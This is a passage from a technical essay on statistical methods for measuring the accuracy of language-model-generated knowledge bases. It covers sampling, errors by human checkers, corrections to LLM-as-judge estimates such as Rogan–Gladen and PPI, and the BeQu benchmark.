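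An analyst who draws entities with equal probability, checks a few facts about each, and averages the entities' accuracies is estimating the 70%. Two-stage weighted cluster sampling estimates the 86%, because it draws entities in proportion to their number of facts and so would draw Bush nine times out of ten (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%). An equal-probability sample can also estimate the 86%, but only if the analyst weights each entity's accuracy by its number of facts.

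In the collections that Marchesin and colleagues tested, entities with fewer facts tended to be slightly more accurate, but Gao and colleagues had found the opposite. In a knowledge base generated by a language model, one might expect entities with few facts to be less accurate, because they are often obscure.

The better average depends on how the knowledge base is used. For someone who loads all of it into another program, the share of true facts matters. The average over entities better describes what a reader sees when looking up one randomly chosen entity. If most readers look up famous people, neither figure describes what they will see. A study should at least state which average it reports.

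### The limits of human checkers

All the intervals so far account only for sampling error. They assume that the checkers' verdicts are right, so a larger sample doesn't correct the checkers' mistakes. Suppose 90% of the facts are true, and a checker wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones and wrongly accepts 25% of the false ones. The checker will then mark 90.7% as true, and as the sample grows, the interval will narrow around 90.7% instead of the true 90%. The error can be much larger if the checker is too strict, because there are more true facts to wrongly reject than false ones to wrongly accept.

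For GPTKB 2.0, one author checked 200 triples by hand and rated 94.5% as true, which gives a Wilson interval of 90.4% to 96.9%. A second author checked 100 of the same triples and rated 90% as true. Switching checkers changed the estimate by 4.5 points, more than the margin of error, though some of that difference may come from the smaller sample. The two gave the same rating to 90 of the 100 triples, but they would have agreed on about 85 by chance because both rated nearly everything as true, so kappa is only about 0.3.

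People could easily disagree about the rated triples that Hu and colleagues give as examples. The checker rated as false the claim that unemployment is a main subject of *The Theory of Wages*, economist John Hicks's book about how labour markets set wages, but another reader might rate it true. Another triple gives the distance from Victoria Street railway station as "Maitland railway station". The checker called this implausible, but it could equally count as false or as not a statement at all.

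Having several people check each fact helps catch careless mistakes. For the DBpedia facts in the simulations above, at least three laypeople judged each fact, and the researchers gave more weight to those who had done well on facts that experts had checked. But Klie and colleagues point out that people can agree and still be wrong, since well-known datasets contain many errors despite high agreement. People who share a misunderstanding of a relation will make the same mistake.

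A human checker and an automatic judge will make the same mistake if they read the same wrong page. For GPTKB 2.0, both relied on text from web searches. Their similar results are some evidence that the judge reads as well as a person does. But if a wrong date has spread across the web, and GPT-5.1 learned it there, both are likely to confirm it. A better test would check at least part of the sample against sources the model probably wasn't trained on, such as archives or printed reference works.

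Such checks take longer, and time is already the main constraint. At 70 seconds per unrelated fact, checking 385 facts takes about seven and a half hours, while checking all of GPTKB v1.5 would take one person almost 1,000 working years. Facts about obscure subjects probably take more than 70 seconds, and settling Vannevar Bush's date of death would take much longer. Marchesin and colleagues assume three experts per fact at $5.71 per expert, or $17.13 per fact. The $14,136 that Hu and colleagues paid OpenAI to generate 100 million triples would therefore cover checking about 825 of them.

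People can't always tell whether a fact is true. Hu and colleagues explain that most of the undecidable triples in GPTKB v1.5 were partly incomprehensible. In the sample of 100, 11 triples were undecided, so accuracy is 75% if they all count as false and 86% if they all count as true. Adding the sampling error at both ends widens the range to about 66% to 91%. Leaving out the undecided triples gives 75 out of 89, or 84%, with an interval of 75% to 90%. A larger sample would narrow these intervals, but it wouldn't settle how to count the undecided triples.

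## Correcting automatic verdicts with a manual sample

People can check a sample of the program's verdicts by hand to estimate how often it is wrong, then use the result to correct its estimate of the share of true facts in the whole collection. The corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on the manual sample alone and less biased than the program's own.

### Cohen and colleagues' audit

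Before GPTKB, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) used a similar procedure to extract facts from GPT-3 in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, starting with a seed entity such as Alan Turing. The main difference was that GPT-3 first listed the relations for an entity and then the objects for each relation. In the simplest version, only 54.6% of the facts about the seed entities were true. The full version, LMCRAWL, also asked about each entity and relation in several wordings, and its prompt included examples with the answer "Don't know", taken from questions that GPT-3 had got wrong. In this version, 83.3% were true.

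The researchers checked about 30% of the facts by hand and the rest with a program. The program searched Google for the subject and relation, and accepted the fact if the object appeared in the first 40 words of the result. This crude test rejected the fact that the Boston Celtics play in the "National Basketball Association (NBA)" because of the abbreviation in brackets.

To measure the program's errors, the researchers examined 500 facts that it had accepted and 500 that it had rejected. Of the accepted facts, 4.1% were wrong, and of the rejected ones, 22% were true. (4.1% of 500 is 20.5 facts, so at least one of these numbers must be approximate.)

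Let *a* be the share of facts that the program accepted. The true facts are the accepted ones that are right plus the rejected ones that are right, so

accuracy = *a*(1 − 0.041) + (1 − *a*)(0.22).

If the program accepted 80% of the facts, this gives 76.7% + 4.4% = 81.1%. The correction is small because the program wrongly accepted 3.3% of all the facts and wrongly rejected 4.4%, and these errors nearly cancel out.

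Cohen and colleagues took the audit as a sign that their automatic figures were probably too low. By this formula, the figures are too low only when *a* is below about 84%. Above that, they are too high, because the program rejects so few facts that its wrong rejections no longer outnumber its wrong acceptances. For the LMCRAWL graphs that went two steps from the seed, the correction would raise the reported 82.0% only to 82.6%.

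The corrected figure also has a sampling error, because another 1,000 audited facts would give slightly different error rates. If *a* comes from a very large collection, its own sampling error is negligible, and

standard error = √[*a*² × 0.041 × 0.959/500 + (1 − *a*)² × 0.22 × 0.78/500].

For *a* = 0.80 this is 0.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.6 points. A simple random sample of 1,000 facts, without the program, would have a margin of 2.4 points. To match the audit without the program, people would need to check about 2,400 facts. The audit is a form of stratified sampling, with the program's verdicts as the strata. It is more precise here because 96% of the facts in one stratum are true and only 22% in the other.

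### Why the two rates don't transfer to another model

The 4.1% and 22% rates both depend on how many of the facts were true to begin with, as did the 88% precision of Adam and Kliegr's judge. The next model therefore needs its own audit.

In the example with *a* = 0.80, the program accepted 94.6% of the true facts and rejected 82.6% of the false ones. The next table keeps these two rates fixed and changes only the accuracy of the generating model:

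| True accuracy | Accepted by the program | Accepted facts that are wrong | Rejected facts that are true | Estimate using the old 4.1% and 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 15.5% | 6% | 63% |
| 81% | 80% | 4.1% | 22% | 81% |
| 95% | 91% | 1.0% | 56% | 89% |

The old rates make a poor model look 13 points better than it is and an excellent one 6 points worse, so they hide much of the difference between models.

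This is a problem even within the original study. Cohen and colleagues drew their audited facts from both the simplest version and LMCRAWL, whose accuracies differ by almost 30 points. The 4.1% and 22% are averages over the two, so probably neither version has exactly those rates.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The two rates that stayed fixed in the table have standard names. *Sensitivity* is the share of true facts that the program accepts, and *specificity* is the share of false facts that it rejects. Since accepted facts are either true ones that the program recognised or false ones that it missed,

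*a* = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (*a* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For the model in the table that gets 50% of its facts right, the program accepts 56%, and the formula gives the correct share, (0.560 + 0.826 − 1)/(0.946 + 0.826 − 1) = 50%.

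Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction for language-model judges. They point out that people often collect hand-labelled examples once, then use the judge on new data with a different share of correct answers. In their simulation of this, Rogan–Gladen was the only unbiased estimator of the five tested. It assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new data as on the hand-labelled examples.

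The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts true and false facts equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. If *n* is the number of facts judged by machine, and people have labelled *m*₁ true and *m*₀ false facts, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + accuracy² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁ + (1 − accuracy)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀] / J².

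The judge that Adam and Kliegr tested on biomedical statements had a sensitivity of 44.4% and a specificity of 93.8%, so J is only 0.38. If it accepts 40.6% of a very large collection, the corrected accuracy is 90%, with a margin of about 5.5 points, even though the judge was measured on 3,438 labelled statements. Checking 139 random facts by hand would give a slightly smaller margin. The estimate also depends heavily on the judge having the same sensitivity on the new facts. If its sensitivity there were 40%, perhaps because the search found fewer relevant pages, the formula would give 80% for a collection that is 90% accurate.

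Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats a hand check with the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity both equal *q*, and the number of labels is large, it does so only for accuracies between

1/2 − √(1/2 − 1/(4(2*q* − 1)²)) and 1/2 + √(1/2 − 1/(4(2*q* − 1)²)).

The judge needs a *q* of at least 85% when accuracy is 50%, and about 93% when accuracy is 90%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Votes for the better answer are partly a matter of taste, so judges may do better on facts.

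The correction is especially unreliable when what is being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so it called 3.2% of the dissimilar pairs similar. If it had called only 3.2% of the 65,704 pairs similar, the corrected share would have been zero. But the 3.2% error rate is based on three errors, and its confidence interval runs from about 1% to 9%. The same problem arises when estimating how many facts are false in a very accurate knowledge base.

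The correction can also be applied directly to false facts. If a judge never contradicts a true claim, the estimated share of false claims is the share it contradicts divided by its sensitivity, the chance that it contradicts a false claim, as in the earlier calculation for LLMpedia's 1.2%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case where this fails. A judge of AI agents that carry out transactions reported no failures, so the corrected rate was also zero, whatever the judge's sensitivity. The paper concludes that only independent human data can put a limit on the true failure rate in such a case.

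### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People check a random sample from the collection they want to measure. They work out how far the program's total was off in the sample, and correct the program's total for the whole collection by that amount:

accuracy = share accepted in the whole collection + (share true in the sample − share accepted in the sample).

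Suppose the program accepts 80% of the facts in a large collection, and people check a random sample of 500 facts from it. They find 16 that the program wrongly accepted and 22 that it wrongly rejected. The program therefore undercounts the correct facts in the sample by 6, or 1.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 81.2%.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, set out three assumptions, which are easy to translate to this case:

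- The checked facts must be a random sample of the collection. If people skip the facts they find hard to decide, the estimate will be biased, and so will an estimate from the hand check alone.
- Nobody may have used the checked facts to develop the judge. A researcher who rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with 500 human verdicts, and then uses those 500 to correct it, will underestimate its errors.
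- The program must have a verdict for every fact, including those for which its search found nothing. An undecided verdict can count as "not accepted".

With a bad judge, the PPI estimate is still right on average, but it may be less precise than the hand check alone. For a very large collection, PPI helps roughly when the share of facts on which the judge and the person disagree is below *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the collection's accuracy. In the example, they disagree on 7.6% of the facts and *p*(1 − *p*) is 15.3%, so PPI improves precision about as much as doubling the number of hand checks. For a collection that is 95% accurate, the limit is only 4.75%. The two people who checked GPTKB 2.0 disagreed on 10% of the triples, so a judge that disagreed with a person that often would make the estimate for such a collection less precise.

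Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the program's verdicts an adjustable weight λ:

accuracy = share true in the sample + λ × (share accepted in the whole collection − share accepted in the sample).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the hand-checked sample. The method chooses λ from the data to make the interval as short as possible, so a useless judge gets a weight close to zero.

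Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods mathematically. For yes-or-no verdicts and a very large collection, the best λ is the share of true facts among the accepted ones minus the share among the rejected ones. With the rates from Cohen and colleagues' audit, that is 0.959 − 0.22 = 0.739. Their formula can be written as 0.22 + 0.739*a*, which has the same coefficient. In large samples the two methods are equivalent if the rates come from an audit of the same collection.

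Chen and colleagues also prove that Rogan–Gladen is never more precise than PPI when both use a random sample from the collection. With the error rates in the example and 500 randomly chosen facts checked by hand, the 95% margins are:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Hand check alone | ±3.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.0 points |
| PPI | ±2.4 points |
| PPI++, or separate rates for accepted and rejected facts | ±2.2 points |

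The saving depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. If the correlation between them is φ, PPI++ reduces the number of hand checks needed for a given margin of error by a fraction φ². In the example, φ is about 0.76, so PPI++ needs 57% fewer hand checks. With a correlation of 0.3, it would need only 9% fewer.

Real judges can be closer to the second case. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 on Chatbot Arena votes, with 10% of the votes (40 to 50 per test) as the human sample. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which makes them nearly useless, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. By the usual formula, the 40 to 50 human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. These judges were so weak that correcting their verdicts removed the bias but gave no more precision than the human votes alone.

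### Using one audit for several models

PPI requires a new manual sample for every collection. Rogan–Gladen avoids this, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for each model's output. This is doubtful for generated facts. A judge that relies on web pages will confirm fewer true facts about obscure people than about famous ones, so its sensitivity will be lower for a model that writes about obscure people. Its specificity will depend on the kind of mistake. A wrong congressional district in the right state is probably harder to spot than a random one.

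Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared audit can go wrong. Two judges marked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. The estimated differences were:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
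| Rogan–Gladen, one audit for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| PPI++, separate audits | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with great confidence and made the raw error much worse. Both judges were far better at marking Qwen's answers (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma's (0.09 and 0.18). PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

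Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing an audit. This would have exposed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. Fiedler therefore uses J to warn against sharing an audit, not to show that sharing is safe. Measuring J for each model already requires hand-checking facts from each, so it usually makes sense to use those facts for PPI++ instead.

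The same caution applies to a single collection with very different parts. A correction can be right for the whole collection but wrong for every relation in it, for example if the judge is too strict about awards and too lenient about occupations. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method for correcting a judge across many groups at once, such as answers from the judge's own model family, which judges tend to favour. The method has been tested on choices between two answers, not on facts, but one could group facts by relation or by how well known the subject is. People would still have to check enough facts in each group to measure the judge's errors.

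Adding more judges does not replace manual checks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes improved accuracy less than expected because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Stronger judges were less biased, but one of the best still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

### The audit of LLMpedia's judge

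Saeed and Razniewski had a person audit the judge that checked LLMpedia's claims against Wikipedia. They drew 33 claims from each of the judge's three verdicts, and the person labelled 37 of the 99 as supported, 24 as contradicted and 38 as undecided. Because the supported total rose by only 4, the researchers conclude that the disagreements largely cancel out and that the headline figure of 68.4% is robust.

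That doesn't follow, because the audit has equal numbers of each verdict and LLMpedia doesn't. The numbers of claims on which the person agreed with the judge follow from the published percentages:

| Judge's verdict | Share of all claims | Person agreed | Each audited claim represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 68.4% | 29 of 33 | 2.07% of all claims |
| Contradicted | 1.2% | 27 of 33 | 0.04% |
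| Undecided | 30.5% | 31 of 33 | 0.92% |

One wrong "supported" verdict therefore matters as much as 57 wrong "contradicted" verdicts. In the balanced sample, both kinds of error have equal weight, so one wrong "supported" verdict can cancel one wrong "contradicted" verdict.

The human total of 37 could come from very different audits. If the person confirmed all 33 claims that the judge had marked as supported and added four that it had left undecided, LLMpedia's corrected share would be 72.1%. If the person confirmed only 29 of them and added six that the judge had marked as contradicted and two that it had left undecided, the corrected share would be 62.2%.

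Saeed and Razniewski don't publish the full table of how the person relabelled each group, but the agreement rates narrow down the corrected share of supported claims. The 29 confirmed claims represent 60.1% of LLMpedia's claims. If the person labelled all eight disagreements in the other two groups as supported, they would add 2.1 points. The corrected share is therefore between 60.1% and 62.2%. The correction raises the supported share in the balanced sample, but lowers it by 6 to 8 points with the real mix of verdicts.

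There are two reasons not to replace 68.4% with 62%. With so few audited claims, the margin of error is about 8 points, so 68.4% is still possible. The published numbers also contradict each other, because the person confirmed 27 of the judge's "contradicted" verdicts but is reported to have used that label only 24 times. If the mistake is in the agreement rates, the correction could be quite different.

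The audit is even less informative about the share of contradicted claims. The person rejected four of the judge's "supported" verdicts. If the evidence contradicted those four claims, they alone would represent 8.3% of all claims, about seven times the judge's 1.2%. With the other possible changes included, the corrected contradicted share could be anywhere from 1% to 11%, before sampling error. The upper bound on GPT-5-mini's accuracy for these subjects, about 99% by the judge's verdicts, could then be as low as 89%.

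For the claims the judge checked against other web pages, the audit covered only ten per verdict. A single supported claim in this sample represents almost 6% of the total, which is too coarse for a useful correction.

A balanced sample is a reasonable way to measure how reliable each verdict is, especially a rare one. For estimating the overall share of supported claims, a sample of 99 claims drawn in proportion to the real mix would have been better, with about 68 supported, one contradicted and 30 undecided. That would have reduced the margin from about 8 points to 6, and the human totals would not have needed reweighting.

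The person also saw the judge's verdict before agreeing or disagreeing, which may have raised the agreement rates. Because the person worked from the same evidence as the judge, the audit can correct misreadings of that evidence but can't establish whether an undecided claim is true. Cohen and colleagues' audit could do this for rejected facts because it asked whether they were true. A similar audit of LLMpedia would be affordable. People could estimate GPT-5-mini's accuracy on these subjects to within about 5 points by researching 100 supported and 100 undecided claims using any source they liked, provided they could settle nearly all of them.

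## Coverage against reliability

A program can usually decide more facts by accepting weaker evidence, but more of its verdicts will be wrong. A lookup that requires an exact match in Wikidata might decide a third of a model's facts with hardly any mistakes, while a judge that reads web pages might decide most of them but make many more mistakes. Which check is better depends on how people will use the verdicts.

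### A strict check and a broad one

Suppose a model generates 1,000 facts, of which 800 are true. It is right on 95% of the 400 facts about well-documented entities and on 70% of the 600 facts about obscure ones. A strict check decides 300 facts, all about well-documented entities, while a broad check decides 850. With invented error rates, the results might be:

| | Strict check | Broad check |
|---|---|---|
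| Supported | 286 true, 2 false | 660 true, 60 false |
| Contradicted | 8 false, 4 true | 105 false, 25 true |
| Undecided | 510 true, 190 false | 115 true, 35 false |
| Coverage | 30% | 85% |
| Reliability | 98% | 90% |
| Supported share of decided facts | 96% | 85% |
| Supported share of all facts | 29% | 72% |

Neither check gives the model's real accuracy of 80%, whether undecided facts count as wrong or as right. The strict check shows only that accuracy is between 29% and 99%, which is almost no information, while the broad check narrows the range to between 72% and 87%.

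The strict check lets through only two false facts, while the broad one lets through 60, or 8% of the facts it supports. At 70 seconds per fact, a person would need almost 14 hours to check the 700 facts the strict check leaves undecided, but only 3 hours for the broad check's 150. The 60 false facts would still be among those the broad check supports, though, and finding them would mean checking all 720, which takes another 14 hours. So the broad check saves no time if nearly every accepted fact has to be right. As *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out, when undecided cases go to somebody else, what matters is the output of the whole system.

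Statisticians know this problem as selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines it with two functions. One, *f*, produces a verdict for each case *x*, and the other, *g*, determines whether to give that verdict (*g* = 1) or to abstain (*g* = 0). Then

coverage = P(*g*(*x*) = 1) and selective risk = E[loss | *g*(*x*) = 1].

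If a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, the selective risk is 1 minus the reliability, or 2% for the strict check and 10% for the broad one. Usually, *g* compares an uncertainty score with a threshold, and raising the threshold makes the check broader.

The best threshold depends on how much harm mistakes do. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who weighed the harm of an error against that of rejecting a case. If a wrong verdict is as bad as having to do 50 hand checks, for example, the program should decide a fact only when its verdict has less than a 2% chance of being wrong. Applying this rule requires a good uncertainty score, and language models' stated confidence is not a reliable one.

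The trade-off also applies only when the program and its sources are fixed. A better judge or a better collection of texts can improve coverage and reliability at the same time.

### Why the decided facts look better than the rest

In the example, the strict check gives an accuracy of 96%, although only 73% of the facts it leaves undecided are true. This difference comes from selection bias, because the check can decide only facts about well-documented entities, which the model gets right more often. The check's few mistakes don't explain the difference, since without them the measured accuracy would be even higher, at 97%.

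LLMpedia shows how much the choice of subjects can matter. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims about subjects that all three tested models had chosen, but 78.6% in a sample from GPT-5-mini's own first 120,000 subjects. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share fell from 79.1% to 64.5%. Saeed and Razniewski also tested GPT-5-mini on the 1,000 most edited Wikipedia articles, where Wikipedia supported 86.0% of its claims, compared with 68.4% for the random sample from the full encyclopedia.

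These differences reflect both accuracy and Wikipedia's thinner coverage of obscure subjects. Even the lower figures exclude subjects without a Wikipedia article. All the sampled subjects one step from Vannevar Bush had an article, but only 51% of those six steps away did. So the 56% support rate for claims at six steps applies only to the better-documented half of the subjects.

Older tests of language models have the same bias. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) lists several, including one limited to 15,000 entities that each had at least 100 statements in Freebase by 2013 and another to subjects with a Wikipedia page.

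### How BeQu works

BeQu, the benchmark introduced in *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026), checks whatever statements a model generates about an entity. To build it, the researchers drew Wikipedia articles at random and kept those with at least 2,000 characters of text and at least 10 statements in Wikidata. Llama 4 Scout then rated each entity from 1 to 5 on how informative, unambiguous and suitable for testing it was. The researchers dropped any entity with a score below 3 and stopped when they had 10,000.

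The evidence for each entity consists of its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, 15 on average. A program cuts these texts into passages of at most 500 characters, about 464 per entity, and picks the ten most relevant to a generated triple. The judge, Gemma 4 26B, reads these ten and marks the triple as supported, contradicted or undecided. It must also choose "undecided" if the passages conflict. In one example, GPT-5.4 named Bruce Goff as the architect of the Donald L. Conner House and placed the house in Norman, Oklahoma, and the judge marked both claims as contradicted.

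The researchers tested 20 models on 500 of the entities, using GPTKB's prompt and checking 1,000 triples per model in each of five runs. They define precision as the supported share of all triples, including undecided ones. Across all models, the judge supported about 64% of the triples, contradicted 11.5% and left 24% undecided. It reached a verdict on 96% of GPT-5 Nano's triples but only 46% of Gemma 3 4B's, so coverage depends on the facts being checked as well as on the checking method.

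The filters favour well-documented entities. Giordano and Razniewski tested whether an entity's popularity affects precision. For GPT-5.4 it made little difference, with precision of 76% for entities with fewer than 20 Wikidata statements and 79% for those with 50 or more. For DeepSeek V3.2 the gap was wider, at 51% and 63%. But even the least popular group had passed the filters, so the test doesn't measure how accurate a model is on entities that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

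The collected texts are also far from complete. The researchers gathered up to 200 documents for each of 100 entities and had a language model identify the new facts in every batch. On average, the first 20 documents contained 55% of the information found in 50 documents and 41% of that found in 200. A true fact can be left undecided because it appears only in a document that BeQu doesn't include, or because it is in the collection but not in the ten passages, which are only about 2% of the text.

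### Testing BeQu's judge

To test the judge, the researchers gave it triples that another program had extracted from the reference texts. It marked 91.5% of the 7,479 triples from Wikipedia articles as supported. The researchers then replaced the objects in some of these triples with objects from other entities, for example giving a person somebody else's birthplace. The judge marked only 2.2% of the altered triples as supported.

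Both results are good, but both tests were fairly easy. In the first, the reference texts contained every fact, but they may not contain every true fact a model generates. In the second, the wrong objects came from unrelated entities, whereas a model's errors tend to be close to the truth, like the wrong congressional district in GPTKB v1.5.

The judge did much worse on triples extracted from web pages, supporting only 56.2% of them. Giordano and Razniewski attribute this to passages that the search missed and triples that were garbled or off-topic. If missed passages account for much of the drop, the judge will also leave undecided many true facts that appear only on the web, and 91.5% would be far too high for those facts.

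Automatic verification agreed with people on 80% of 200 verdicts. Agreement was 84% on the half that were about generated triples, though with only 100 triples the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 90%. It was 75% on the other half, which were about whether a model's output covered a fact from the reference texts.

Some of the disagreement may come from the judge's strictness. One model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, and the judge left this undecided because the passages mentioned only Kolkata, which includes Rajarhat. Such strictness lowers coverage but does not cause the judge to accept false facts.

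### A cautious model and a cautious check

A model can be cautious about what it states, just as a check can be cautious about what it decides. In BeQu, GPT-5 Nano produced only four triples per entity, with a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 8.9%. Gemini 3 Flash produced 45, with a precision of 64.0% and a recall of 34.9%. (Recall here is the share of the facts extracted from the reference texts that the model's output covers.)

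A fixed schema, or vocabulary of relations, has a similar effect. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to use relations from Wikidata or from Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to label their data. In some runs the prompt also contained a list of permitted relations:

| Prompt for GPT-5.4 | Triples per entity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of relations | 25 | 71% | 25% |
| Schema.org, no list | 22 | 71% | 22% |
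| Wikidata, no list | 14 | 74% | 20% |
| Wikidata, with list | 7 | 83% | 13% |
| Schema.org, with list | 8 | 84% | 12% |

Most of the change comes from the list, since naming a schema without one hardly raised precision. DeepSeek V3.2 reacted to the Schema.org list much as GPT-5.4 did, with higher precision and about half the recall. But Llama 4 Scout's precision rose from 52% to 64% with no loss of its already very low recall, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

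In this trade-off, changing the prompt changes which facts the model generates and can change their accuracy. The trade-off between the strict and the broad check affects only which of those facts are decided by a program, not the facts themselves or their accuracy.

BeQu's precision depends on both how accurate the facts are and whether the check can confirm them, so a higher figure can be hard to interpret. A model given a list of standard relations may leave out facts it is unsure of, which would make its output more accurate. But standard facts, such as birth dates and locations, are also more likely to appear in the reference texts, so the judge could mark more of them as supported even if accuracy stayed the same.

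The contradicted share helps distinguish between these explanations. For Llama 4 Scout, it fell from 26% to 14.5% with the Schema.org list, while the undecided share stayed at 22%, so the model probably did make fewer mistakes.

### Facts about things that don't exist

Giordano and Razniewski also made up 100 entities, including the Valdora Strait, the International Airport of Andorra and the National Archive of Future Events. The prompt included an instruction to return an empty list for any unfamiliar subject. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 78 entities but produced 213 triples about the other 22. DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 triples about 43 entities, and Llama 4 Scout produced 617 about 91.

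Answer length doesn't help identify invented entities. DeepSeek gave about 45 triples for each invented entity it described, compared with an average of 37 for real ones. An empty answer isn't a reliable sign either, since GPT-5.4 also returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people. The researchers suspect that its safety training makes it less likely to give facts about people.

Searching for contradicting evidence works badly for invented entities because nobody writes a page saying that the Valdora Strait doesn't exist. A careful judge will leave facts about them undecided, and a study that reports only decided facts will leave them out. Suppose 100 of the false facts in the opening example concern invented entities. If the model stopped generating these, its accuracy would rise from 80% to 89%, but the strict check would give 96% in both cases.

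One exception is that travel sites mention that Andorra has no airport, because travellers ask. But a search may also find the Andorra–La Seu d'Urgell Airport, which is across the border in Spain, and a careless judge could use that page to support facts about the invented Andorran airport.

It is better to check first whether the entity exists, and one easy way is to ask the model. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on 62,411 non-existent terms and names built from parts of real ones, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike". GPT-OSS 20B, at its low reasoning setting, treated such an entity as real only 5% of the time when asked whether it existed, but gave an answer 80% of the time when asked where it was or took place. The figures for Gemini 3.6 Flash were 9% and 28%. GPTKB's prompt is also worded as if the subject exists, so asking about existence first could remove many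 invented entities.

Filtering out invented entities this way could also remove real ones. The models' tendency to decline questions about invented things correlated strongly with their tendency to decline questions about rare real things (0.78), and much less with their tendency to decline questions about common things (0.31). The filtered knowledge base might therefore lose many of the obscure entities that make it interesting.

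Searching for the name in a very large collection of text is probably safer. Jung and Gonen counted a name as non-existent if it had no exact match in 3.4 billion documents, and a web search flagged only 4.6% of the names they checked this way as existing. A name's absence from so much text is much stronger evidence than a fact's absence from Wikidata, because almost every notable entity is mentioned somewhere. The search still has to allow for spelling variants, and a matching page may be about something else with the same name.

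### How independent is the evidence?

A web page that supports a generated fact is weaker evidence if the page and the model both got the fact from the same source. Language models learn from Wikipedia, and BeQu uses the Wikipedia article as evidence. Wikipedia and Wikidata pages also make up 21% of its web documents.

For well-documented subjects, this overlap may not distort the results much. If 1% of Wikipedia's statements were wrong and a model had learned them all, checking the model against Wikipedia would overstate its accuracy by about one percentage point. The greater danger is treating copies as separate confirmations. *Wikipedia Text Reuse* (Alshomary, Völske and colleagues, 2018) found 1.6 million cases of reused Wikipedia text in a sample of other websites. Suppose two pages each have a 5% chance of giving a wrong date. If they are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases.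 If the second page has a 50% chance of copying its date from the first, both are wrong in about 2.6% of cases, roughly ten times as often.

Similar wording doesn't guarantee the same facts. On a standard measure of word similarity, Grokipedia, an encyclopedia generated by xAI, was about twice as close to Wikipedia as GPT-5-mini's articles on the same 1,000 subjects. But Wikipedia supported only 79.1% of Grokipedia's claims, compared with 86.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

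Text written by language models is a newer problem. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 5 million web pages and corrected for errors in the programs that detect machine-written text. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by 8 percentage points a year. The estimated share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected, such as those of small businesses and local organisations.

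Pages about obscure subjects are often on those less connected sites. Obscure subjects therefore have the least evidence, and that evidence is also the least independent. Many of these pages may be accurate, since the estimate includes human text that a model has only edited. But a judge could find a page on which a similar model made the same mistake as the model being tested. Projects such as LLMpedia, which has put a million generated articles online, could add to the problem if search engines return their articles as evidence.

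For older facts, a check could use only archived pages from before 2022, when AI-generated text was still rare. These pages would still include copies of Wikipedia, so a program would also have to group pages with similar wording and count each group as one source.

The judge isn't fully independent of the generating model either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), statistical methods that assume independent errors fail when models make the same errors.

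Google made both BeQu's judge and Gemini 3 Flash, the model with the highest overall score. Bias towards Google's models probably doesn't explain that score, because the judge had passages to read and Google's Gemma 3 4B came last.

### Choosing a check

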